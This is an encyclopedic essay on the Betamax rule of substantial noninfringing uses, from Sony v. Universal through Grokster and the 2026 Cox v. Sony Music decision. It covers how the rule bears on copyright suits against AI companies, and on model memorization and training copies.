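# The Betamax rule on substantial noninfringing uses and the makers of general-purpose AI

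## The 1984 rule for video recorders and its limit in 2005

Under the Betamax rule in United States copyright law, a company that sells a tool for copying is not liable merely because some buyers use it to infringe, as long as the tool is capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The U.S. Supreme Court established the rule in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), a case about the Betamax home video recorder. The Court limited it in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, and in March 2026 made it half of a two-part test of intent in *Cox v. Sony Music*. The rule now matters to the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks at a user's request, most of them lawful.

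### Who answers for an infringement

Direct infringement means copying, distributing or otherwise using a protected work oneself, without permission or a legal excuse. Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, and copyright law has two forms of it. A contributory infringer helps or encourages another person's infringement. A vicarious infringer can control the infringer and gets a direct financial benefit from the infringement. For example, a dance hall owner who hires an orchestra to play for paying customers is liable if it plays protected songs without permission, even if the owner doesn't know what is on the program. A landlord isn't liable for a tenant's infringement if he only collects a fixed rent and takes no part in it. Judges developed both forms from the common law, not from the text of the Copyright Act, and have never clearly separated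 the two.

The Supreme Court's early case on the subject was Kalem v. Harper Brothers (1911). Kalem had filmed the novel *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film to dealers, who arranged the screenings. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held Kalem liable because it had not only expected the infringing shows but "invoked" them by advertisement. He remarked that "nice questions" may arise about when the seller of an ordinary article of commerce becomes an accomplice. *"Nice Questions" Unanswered*, by Post, Bridy and Sandefur, takes its title from that remark.

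### The patent provision

In patent law, Congress did write down the rules on liability for other people's infringement. Section 271(b) of title 35 of the US Code imposes liability on anyone who "actively induces infringement of a patent". Section 271(c) covers sellers of parts and materials. As it stood in 1984, it made the seller of a component liable if the component formed a material part of a patented invention and the seller knew it was especially made or adapted for infringing that patent. It exempted any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use", meaning an ordinary product with real lawful uses.

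The Supreme Court in *Sony* justified the exemption on the ground that a finding of contributory infringement normally has the same effect as placing the article inside the patent. For example, if selling ordinary ink to an unlicensed user of a patented printing machine were infringement, the patent owner could decide who sells ink, a commodity the inventor did not invent. The Court in *Grokster* added a reason based on fault. A court can fairly presume that a seller intends infringement when the product is "good for nothing else", but it cannot presume this about a seller of ink.

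### Sony v. Universal

In 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in federal court in California. Sony's Betamax recorder had its own tuner and a timer, so an owner could tape one channel while watching another, or tape a program while out of the house. The studios said that owners who taped their films and series were infringing and that Sony was liable for it. They asked for damages, a share of Sony's profits and an order to stop Sony from making and selling the machine. They also sued one Betamax owner, a client of their law firm, but sought nothing from him.

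Sony won at trial in 1979. Two years later the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that Sony sold the recorders mainly for copying television programs and that virtually all such programs were under copyright. The Supreme Court heard argument twice, then reversed the Ninth Circuit by five votes to four on January 17, 1984.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, reached the rule by elimination. The studios relied on Kalem, which they read as covering anyone who supplies the means of infringement and advertises it. Stevens answered that Kalem had supplied the work itself, whereas Sony supplied a machine and the studios broadcast the programs. He then set aside the dance hall cases and others like them, in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer and could control the use of the works. Sony's only contact with its customers was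 at the sale. The one remaining possible ground was that Sony had sold recorders with constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known some buyers would copy without permission. No copyright precedent supported liability on that ground alone, so Stevens turned to patent law as the closest analogy.

The facts supported the worry about overgrown monopolies. Universal and Disney together held well below 10 percent of television programming, yet a ruling in their favor would have given them power over a machine that people also used to record everyone else's programs. The studios had suggested that a royalty on each recorder would satisfy them, but Stevens saw this as only an offer to license a monopoly they did not have.

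Stevens then worded the test in three ways within a page. Selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the product is "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes". Indeed, he wrote, it "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Applying the test, he asked whether the Betamax was "capable of commercially significant noninfringing uses". The first wording concerns what buyers do with the product today. The second also counts uses that have yet to develop. The third covers future uses too, but it seems to require a lawful use with some market behind it. A new device that most early buyers use to infringe could fail the first and pass the second, and a lawful use that interests only a few archivists might not satisfy the third. The word "merely" suggests that the second wording is the actual test and the first just an easy way of meeting it. Stevens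 did not settle the matter. He declined to say how much use is commercially significant, because one use of the Betamax met the standard "however it is understood".

The noninfringing use was private time-shifting, which meant recording a program to watch it once later and then erasing it. Stevens had two separate grounds for calling this noninfringing. The first was that some copyright holders permitted it. Officials of the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they did not object to home taping. A public television station in Los Angeles published a guide that allowed some home taping of 62 of its 107 programs. Fred Rogers, whose children's program reached more than three million families a day, called taping a real service to them. The second ground was fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs factors such as the purpose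 of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. The copying was private and noncommercial, viewers had been invited to watch the programs free of charge, and the studios had not shown any likely harm.

The fair use finding is separate from the rule for sellers of devices, though people often confuse the two. The finding is about what viewers did, and it is narrow because the trial had not dealt with pay television or with passing tapes on to others. The rule for sellers does not depend on it. The trial court had held that Sony would escape liability even if home recording were infringement, and Stevens wrote that a seller with no direct involvement in infringement could not be liable where so many producers welcomed the taping. The rule also does not help a defendant that does the copying itself. Stevens noted that the consent of other copyright owners would be "wholly irrelevant"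 in a suit for direct infringement, so a company that copies books to train an AI model needs a different defense.

Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting with three colleagues, would have measured actual use. Under his test, a seller would not be liable if a significant portion of the product's use was noninfringing. It would be liable if virtually all of the use was infringing and no one would buy the product for its lawful uses alone, because it would then be purposely profiting from infringement. Blackmun thought time-shifting was not fair use, so the proportion of infringing use mattered to him. The trial court had declined to make a finding on that proportion, so he would have sent the case back. He objected most to the word "capable", arguing that only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to think up some lawful use for a copying machine.

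Blackmun also accused the majority of confusing liability with remedy. A court could find Sony liable and still leave the Betamax on the market, with a royalty for the studios or with circuitry that let broadcasters block the taping of particular programs. Austria and West Germany already put royalties on products used for copying. Blackmun's argument is a good objection to the fear that a ruling against Sony would have deprived the public of recorders. It is a weaker objection to Stevens's point about monopoly, because a royalty would still give copyright owners a claim on every recorder, including those used to tape only baseball.

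### Napster and Aimster

Sony had no further connection to a recorder after a shop sold it, but the operator of an online service stays connected to its users and can often see or stop what they do. By 2001, the courts had to decide whether this connection affected the operator's liability for its users' copyright infringement.

In the case against Napster, a service for swapping music files, the plaintiffs presented evidence that 87 percent of the files on the service were copyrighted. According to CCBJ, a journal for corporate lawyers, Napster was liable because it knew of the infringement, took no steps to prevent it and kept the central index through which users found the music. In A&M Records v. Napster, the Ninth Circuit required that the operator have "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", a standard Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg later quoted in *Grokster*. On this reading,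 lawful uses protect an operator that knows only in general that some users infringe, until it learns of particular infringing files and does nothing.

The Seventh Circuit took a different approach in June 2003, when Judge Richard Posner, in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, upheld an injunction that had shut down Aimster, a similar service. He rejected the argument that the rule covers products but not services. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine singled out this point as significant in *7th Circuit Affirms Preliminary Injunction Shutting Down Aimster* (2003). But Posner made the protection conditional. A supplier must first show that people actually use the service lawfully, or will. The court then estimates how large the lawful and unlawful uses are. If the unlawful uses are substantial, the supplier must also show that eliminating them, or at least reducing them substantially, would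 have been "disproportionately costly".

In *Aimster Loses*, the computer scientist Ed Felten read this as a limited duty to redesign a service. Levinson (2007), in *Aimster and Optimal Targeting*, saw in it the economic theory of gatekeeper liability, which holds a party responsible when it is well placed to prevent other people's wrongs. Such a duty is hard to find in *Sony*. The studios had asked the trial court to order Sony to make its recorders incapable of taping copyrighted works, but they did not get that order. Posner's weighing also had little effect on the outcome in *Aimster*, because Aimster had failed at the first step. As Justice Stephen Breyer (2005) pointed out in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.*, Aimster could not show that anyone ever used the service for a purpose other than infringement.

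### Grokster and the inducement rule

Grokster and a second company, StreamCast, gave away software that let users fetch files directly from each other's computers. The software had no central index like Napster's, so neither company knew which files its users were copying at a given moment. The Ninth Circuit applied its Napster standard and cleared both companies, because the software had lawful uses and its design kept them from knowing about specific infringements at a time when they could have acted.

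All nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to set that judgment aside. Justice David Souter explained that under *Sony* a court may not presume intent merely because a company designed or distributed a product that it knows some people misuse, but the court need not ignore actual evidence of intent. The Court therefore adopted patent law's rule on inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringements, whatever lawful uses the device has. The distributor must have shown that object by clear expression or other affirmative steps. Knowing that users infringe is not enough, nor is providing ordinary services such as technical support and updates.

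Souter stressed three kinds of evidence.

- Both companies went after Napster's former users, a known source of demand for infringing copies. StreamCast drafted an advertisement asking where the users went "when the lights went off at Napster". The Court counted such drafts as evidence of purpose even if the company never released them.
- Neither company tried to develop filters or any other means of reducing infringement.
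- Both earned their money from advertisements shown to users, so their income grew with the volume of use, and most of that use was infringing.

The second and third kinds count only alongside other evidence of unlawful purpose. Souter wrote that the business model alone would not justify an inference of unlawful intent. He treated the lack of filtering similarly in footnote 12. When a device is capable of substantial noninfringing uses, a court with no other evidence of intent cannot hold the supplier liable for contributory infringement just because it did nothing to stop users from infringing. The footnote does not mention Posner's test, but the two are hard to reconcile. Posner would have required a supplier to justify its failure to take precautions even if its product had real lawful uses, while under footnote 12 that failure alone cannot make the supplier liable.

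### How much lawful use is substantial

Since inducement was enough to decide the appeal, Souter did not decide what "substantial" means. Six justices addressed the question in two concurrences, which drew opposite conclusions from the same survey.

An expert for the studios and record companies sampled the files available through Grokster and counted 75 percent as infringing and another 15 percent as likely infringing. That left about 10 percent that were apparently lawful, which Breyer compared with the figures in the *Sony* record. Recording sports had made up 7.3 percent of all Betamax use, and adding religious and educational programs brought the share to roughly 9 percent. The producers of these programs had told the Court that they did not object to the recording. Breyer argued in 2005 that Grokster's 10 percent was substantial because 9 percent had been enough in 1984.

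Ginsburg did not accept that the last 10 percent of files was lawful, because the expert had said only that there was too little information to tell what those files were. The companies' other evidence was a set of written declarations, some of them hearsay. One film archivist declared that he welcomed the sharing of his films over Grokster, then testified that he had "no understanding of Grokster" and did not know whether any user had shared one. Ginsburg also argued that even a large number of lawful copies could be insubstantial if it was a small share of the total, so on her view 100 million lawful files out of a billion could still be insubstantial.

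| | Betamax | Grokster |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful share, as Breyer counted it | about 9% | about 10% |
| What the share counts | recordings that owners made | files available to download |
| Plaintiffs' share of the material | well below 10% | 70 to 75% |
| State of the evidence | full trial | no trial |

The two percentages are less alike than they look because the Betamax figure is a share of what people did with the machine, while the Grokster figure is a share of the files on offer. Souter noted that there was little evidence of which files users actually downloaded. Breyer's comparison also leaves out fair use. Once unauthorized time-shifting counts as lawful, most Betamax use was lawful, and nothing similar was true of Grokster. Breyer answered that Stevens had treated the authorized recording as sufficient by itself. That is a fair reading of the 1984 opinion, and Stevens joined Breyer's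 concurrence. Breyer could also argue that the 1984 evidence had been no more rigorous, since Blackmun had complained then that the sports figure was a "tenuous basis" for the majority's conclusion.

Breyer and Ginsburg also disagreed about how to weigh future uses. Breyer conceded that 10 percent lawful use, if fixed for all time, might not be enough. But he relied on the word "capable", which he took to mean a plausible and not just theoretical prospect of lawful use. He listed lawful uses already growing on such networks, including the exchange of research data, public domain films and free software. In his view, the rule exposes a supplier to liability only if people will use the product "almost exclusively" to infringe. He argued that a stricter test would leave inventors guessing how a court might later weigh their product, and a wrong guess could bring statutory damages of $750 to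 $30,000 for each infringed work. Ginsburg found no near-exclusivity test in *Sony*. She wanted evidence of a reasonable prospect that substantial lawful uses would develop for these companies' own software, rather than for file-sharing technology in general.

Each concurrence had three votes. The remaining three justices joined neither, and the Court put no number on "substantial".

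## What a copyright owner must now prove when users infringe with AI

Copyright owners suing AI companies over their users' infringement used to argue that the company knew about the infringement and substantially helped it. The Supreme Court rejected that theory, known as material contribution, in *Cox v. Sony Music* on March 25, 2026. An owner alleging contributory infringement must now prove that the company intended the infringement, and the Court recognized only two ways to prove intent.

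### Cox v. Sony Music

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal uploads and downloads to particular internet addresses. In the US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years. Cox responded to repeated notices with warnings and suspensions, and after 13 notices a subscriber risked losing service. By the music companies' count, Cox terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified.

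A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed on vicarious liability, because Cox earned the same flat fee whatever its subscribers did online, and ordered a new assessment of damages. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had kept supplying its service to people it knew would use it to infringe. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa traces this theory, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, to a 1971 Second Circuit decision.

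All nine justices voted to reverse. Thomas, writing for seven, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. To prove that intent, an owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

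The ruling strengthened the Betamax defense. Since 1984, courts had been unable to presume intent merely from the sale of a product with substantial lawful uses, but an owner could still argue that the seller knew of particular infringements and helped anyway. The ruling removed that argument, so a provider whose service has substantial lawful uses is contributorily liable only if it encourages infringement. Thomas did not say how much lawful use is substantial, so the disagreement between Breyer and Ginsburg in *Grokster* is still unresolved. He took his definition from Ginsburg's concurrence, but Ochoa points out that she never used the word "tailored" or suggested that her two grounds were the only ones.

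Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting owners to two theories. The Court had said in *Grokster* that the 1984 rule was never meant to exclude fault-based liability under the common law. Sotomayor would therefore have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which covers someone who helps a wrongdoer with the intent that the wrong succeed. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. She also argued that the ruling makes part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 pointless. The act protects internet companies from secondary liability if, among other things, they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and they no longer need that protection much. Thomas answered that the act only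 creates defenses and does not make anyone liable.

Cox would have won under Sotomayor's test too, because a notice identified an internet connection, not the person using it. That person could be anyone in the household, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password or one of many students in university housing. An AI company might do worse under the same test. When people type requests to a chatbot through personal accounts, the company can often tell which account asked for which song lyrics. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge is not enough to make the company liable.

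The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. It added that Congress could change this by writing its own standard for secondary liability into the Copyright Act, as it did for patents.

### Products, services and ignored notices

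Ochoa's main criticism is that Thomas overlooked the difference between a product and a service. The distinction matters, as it did in the Napster and Aimster cases, because a service provider stays connected to its users. It may at first know as little about them as Sony knew about its buyers, but once it learns that a particular user infringes, it must decide whether to keep serving that user. Ochoa describes Thomas's statement of the law as essentially the Betamax rule with "service" substituted for "product".

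This objection is stronger against an AI company than against Cox. Thomas noted that internet providers know little about how people use their service and cannot directly control it. A chatbot's operator receives every prompt, and its computers generate every reply. A court could start from those facts to confine *Cox* to internet access, but the rule Thomas stated does not depend on them. The Fourth Circuit had relied on Cox's knowledge of particular accounts, and the Supreme Court still reversed. Ochoa, who would have preferred Sotomayor's approach, accepts that on a literal reading of the decision, even knowledge of specific infringing files is not enough for liability without affirmative steps to promote infringement.

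A federal court in California nevertheless distinguished *Cox* within a week. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, decided on March 31, 2026, a photographer's company alleged that Twitter, now called X, had done nothing about more than 100 takedown notices it had sent. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that the court drew the distinction in a footnote: Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement, whereas Twitter had allegedly ignored notices about specific works. All three of the plaintiff's copyright theories survived the motion to dismiss. The firm reads the case to mean, at least provisionally, that *Cox* does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement.

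That reading is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's opinion. Thomas mentioned Cox's warnings only as evidence that Cox had not induced infringement. He also repeated that a company is not contributorily liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it, which is roughly what the photographer alleged against Twitter. Even so, an AI company that ignores notices about particular works takes some risk, at least until an appeals court rules on the point.

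### The claims against OpenAI and Anthropic

The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft partly on the theory that people use ChatGPT to reproduce the newspapers' articles, which would make the users direct infringers and the companies contributory infringers. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let the claim proceed. He relied on OpenAI's continuing relationship with its users, the same difference from *Sony* that Ochoa later raised against *Cox*.

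After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written claims and answers without any evidence. The Times gave up its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI in June 2026. According to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, on the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the newspaper's proposed new complaint dropped that claim but added a contributory claim against Microsoft. The Times accused Microsoft of building a computing platform "exclusively for OpenAI" and designing it to train models on copyrighted works. This claim suited the *Cox* test much better because the direct infringer was now OpenAI itself, and the service was a platform custom-built for one customer rather than a chatbot that the public uses for all kinds of lawful work.

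Judge Stein issued two orders in August 2026, both quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*. He dismissed with prejudice the newspapers' material contribution claims over users' infringement, so they cannot bring those claims again. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add their new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints. He denied OpenAI's motion as moot, since the newspapers had already "agreed to exactly what OpenAI sought". The court did not rule on whether ChatGPT has substantial noninfringing uses or whether OpenAI induced anyone to infringe, so these orders do not establish that ChatGPT is protected.

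The publisher Ziff Davis fared slightly better than the newspapers because it may refile part of its contributory infringement claim. That part concerned newer models, including o3 and GPT-5, and the court had put it on hold before Judge Stein dismissed it without prejudice.

Before *Cox*, Concord and other music publishers were suing Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the two sides disputed whether users had infringed and what Anthropic knew. Judge Eumi Lee in California dismissed the contributory and vicarious claims in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025), the publishers had failed to establish either point. Lee let them amend their complaint, and the new version alleged that "countless users" had asked Claude for their lyrics. In October 2025 she let both claims proceed. She found "a plausible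 basis" for inferring the knowledge that contributory infringement then required, in an order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025).

Less than four weeks after *Cox*, Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), filed on April 20, sought to drop both claims permanently. Anthropic had declined to agree, and its motion for summary judgment was due that day. On April 24, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026), Lee explained that a notice can be used only to end a whole suit, not to remove single claims from it. She gave the parties until May 15 to agree on the withdrawal; otherwise, the publishers would have to ask for permission to amend. By May 21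 the publishers had filed a complaint without the two claims, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

The publishers gave no reason in their notice. *Cox* probably explains why they dropped the contributory claim, but it explains less well why they dropped the vicarious claim, because the Supreme Court had declined to review vicarious liability. In a second suit against Anthropic, filed in January 2026, the publishers dropped the vicarious claim without prejudice. Wieduwilt reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* that they kept a contributory claim against two Anthropic founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. They allege in that claim that the two founders directed employees to download pirated works, so it concerns copying inside the company rather than what Claude's users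 do.

These withdrawals are good evidence of how copyright lawyers read *Cox*, but they are not precedents, and a different plaintiff could still bring an inducement claim against either company.

### What counts as the product

General-purpose models have many lawful uses, so a copyright owner will have difficulty showing that an AI product is tailored to infringement. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, the authors who sued the chip maker avoided this problem by focusing on a small part of what the company supplied. NVIDIA offers a software toolkit called the NeMo Megatron Framework, which customers use to build and train language models. The authors alleged that the toolkit included scripts, or small automated programs, for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training, and that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that its framework was a general-purpose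 platform, like Cox's internet service.

On May 5, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the contributory claim. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the authors had targeted only the scripts, and the court found it plausible that the scripts had no noninfringing use. Because the court had to accept the authors' allegations as true at this stage, NVIDIA can still dispute what the scripts were for and whether The Pile contained these authors' works. NVIDIA could also argue that even the scripts have a lawful use, since the dataset includes material such as Wikipedia articles and scientific papers.

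The result depended on what the court treated as the product. The toolkit as a whole would probably have passed the Betamax test. Stevens considered the whole recorder in 1984 and Thomas considered the whole internet service in 2026, but neither explained how to decide what counts as the product. The patent provision behind the rule gives some support for judging components separately, since it covers those "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. But a court that divides a product finely enough could find an unlawful part in many useful tools.

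One reasonable limit is to require that the part do a separate job. A customer could run NVIDIA's scripts for one purpose and otherwise leave them alone. A chatbot's ability to recite a song is not separate in this way, because the same model also answers questions and writes code. If courts accept this limit, *Nazemian* is a greater risk for the things that companies supply around a model than for the model itself. These include download tools and could include an add-on trained only to draw one studio's character.

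### Encouraging users to infringe

In Andersen v. Stability AI, artists brought an early inducement claim over AI against the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved* reported that Judge William Orrick allowed the claim in 2024. The artists had cited a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick also found it plausible that Stability had designed the model to facilitate infringement. That second reason would be harder to rely on after *Cox*. Without other evidence of encouragement, it is an argument that the product is tailored to infringement, and Stable Diffusion has plenty of lawful uses.

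Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had more direct evidence in their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), MiniMax marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". It advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated pictures and videos of the studios' characters, and paid Instagram users to do the same. It kept offering the service after the studios sent a letter documenting the infringement and demanding that it stop.

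In April 2026, Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios sued along with MiniMax, argued that it had neither induced infringement nor tailored a service to infringement. As AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026) notes, the company also objected that the studios had generated the 52 sample videos themselves, and that an owner cannot infringe its own copyright. This matters because a contributory claim requires direct infringement by someone else.

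Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. refused to dismiss the case on May 22, 2026. He found that the samples made it plausible that Hailuo readily produces infringing images when prompted. The advertising was enough to support the contributory claim because it was an affirmative step to induce infringement. This reasoning is close to *Grokster*, where the Court relied on the companies' efforts to attract former Napster users. The studios still have to prove their allegations, but they do not have to show that Hailuo lacks lawful uses.

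The same studios are also suing Midjourney, which runs an image generator. In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt for judgment on the pleadings on the contributory claim, as OpenAI had done in New York. It argued that there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). Unlike the Times, the studios opposed the motion. They argued that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which in their view allows claims of intentionally promoting infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). They called their complaints "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). They added that the motion did not address their separate theory of vicarious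 liability.

On such a motion, the judge takes the studios' allegations as true, so a lack of evidence is not a sufficient answer. Kronstadt must decide whether the studios allege specific acts of encouragement, like MiniMax's advertisements, or only that Midjourney knew what its users were doing and let them continue. The parties finished their briefs in late August, and the motion was still pending on October 17, 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

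## Whether an AI model is like a video recorder

AI companies can answer claims over what people do with their models by arguing that the user decides what to make, just as a Betamax owner decided what to tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued for this comparison in an essay on the 1984 decision. A model produces nothing until someone types a request, and most requests are lawful. If copyright owners could sue the toolmaker over the rest, they would gain a veto over a technology that people mostly use lawfully. EFF accepts that users who generate infringing works may be liable, but points out that they seldom have enough money to be worth suing.

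Defense lawyers have argued much the same in court. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann 2024) cites Microsoft's argument that copyright law should not block language models any more than it blocked video recorders. Anthropic argued that typical users don't ask Claude for existing song lyrics, because free websites supply them faster. OpenAI complained that the New York Times had pasted long excerpts of its own articles into ChatGPT to make it produce the rest. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's claim by suggesting that it could also sue a toothpick company, since a person with precise enough measurements and the right code could "find" a Times article in a toothpick's dimensions.

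The comparison works well against contributory claims, which since *Cox* depend on whether the company encouraged infringement or supplied something with no real lawful use. It is less helpful when a copyright owner claims that the company made the copies itself or controlled the people who did.

### Copies made in training

A Betamax was sold with no programs in it, but the maker of an AI model copies a huge number of works to train it. The Betamax rule never covered a company's own copying. Clifford Chance's *AI and Copyright* (2026) recommends analyzing training and outputs separately, because treating them as one process confuses the legal issues.

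The main defense for training is fair use, and the law on it is unsettled. In 2025, Judges William Alsup and Vince Chhabria found the purpose of training language models highly transformative, but Mass Law Blog notes that Chhabria also thought training could harm authors by helping others flood the market with substitutes. The Third Circuit has since ruled against a startup that used Westlaw's material to build a legal research tool, but it stressed that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

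Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, argues that courts should not need fair use here. Copyright protects expression, and in his view a training copy that no human will read makes no use of expression. He compares making such a copy to using a book as a doorstop. This argument depends on people not seeing the expression, but sometimes they do.

### Memorization

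A model memorizes training material when it retains the material in a form that lets someone reproduce it exactly or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann require that the material be a substantial portion of a single work. They distinguish memorization from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy. Memorization happens during training, so a memorized work is in the model whether or not anyone extracts it.

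This also answers Cowen, because all the information in the toothpick example comes from the person decoding it. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point with ChatGPT, which will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* if a user types it in and asks for it back. It will also repeat a parody about a diner they had just made up, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization. The Times's examples are different because ChatGPT continued the articles with text that was not in the prompt. In a 2023 experiment, researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200, using prompts unrelated to the output.

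A 2025 study by Hayes, Swanberg, Chaudhari and colleagues, which Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss, measured how the number of attempts affects how much training text a model reproduces. The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly, in one try, always picking the most likely next token. Hayes and colleagues instead allowed repeated tries and had the model choose tokens with some randomness, as commercial products generally do. They tested Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, on emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. The usual test extracted 1.3 percent of the passages, and the new one extracted up to 9.04 percent. The model needed far more tries to produce text it had not trained on, so luck does not explain the result.

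Those percentages are weak evidence of the rate for today's commercial models, and they concern emails rather than novels or songs. Exact matching also misses copies that differ by a single word. But the experiments establish that models retain some training text, and the amount depends partly on the maker's choices. In one earlier study, removing duplicates from the training data cut memorization from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Sony had no comparable influence over which programs its customers recorded.

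US law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", either directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized, just as a computer drive is a copy of the films stored on it. In both cases, people need a machine to perceive the work. The Supreme Court took a narrower view in 1908, when it ruled that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music, but Congress gave composers rights over the rolls the following year.

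If a court agrees, the company that made the model has made a copy, and the Betamax rule is no defense because liability for direct infringement does not depend on intent. Cooper and Grimmelmann do not say that AI companies should lose, since a court could still find the memorized copy to be fair use, especially if users never see it. The Second Circuit, for example, held that it was fair use for Google to keep complete scans of books while showing searchers only snippets.

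They do think memorization refutes Bracha's claim that training extracts only unprotected information about works. If a model can output an author's paragraphs, it must have kept them in some form. Bracha's better fallback argument is that a machine may have to keep some expression in order to learn the unprotected patterns. Researchers have not settled whether it must, but the effect of removing duplicates from the training data suggests that makers can avoid keeping at least some of that expression.

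Cooper and Grimmelmann also object to the comparison because a Betamax was neutral. It taped *Bride of Frankenstein* and *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood* equally well, whereas a model reproduces only the works it has memorized. This difference is real, but it matters less in court because a product can pass the Betamax test without treating all works alike.

### The Munich and London rulings

Two European courts ruled on whether a model holds copies in November 2025, a week apart, and reached opposite results.

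In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London considered Getty's argument that the Stable Diffusion model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. Getty had dropped its claim over the model's training because it could not show that the training took place there. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but held that this one was not because it did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

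In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law, even though the models contained the words only as numerical values. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in the outputs.

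The two courts had different evidence. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs, but did not contend that the model contained them. GEMA could point to lyrics that the model had displayed. The English ruling is therefore weak authority against Cooper and Grimmelmann, who describe an experiment in which researchers extracted a near-exact copy of a training photograph from an early version of Stable Diffusion. A claimant with similar evidence about its own pictures might do better in London. Neither ruling binds American courts. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

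### Who makes the copy

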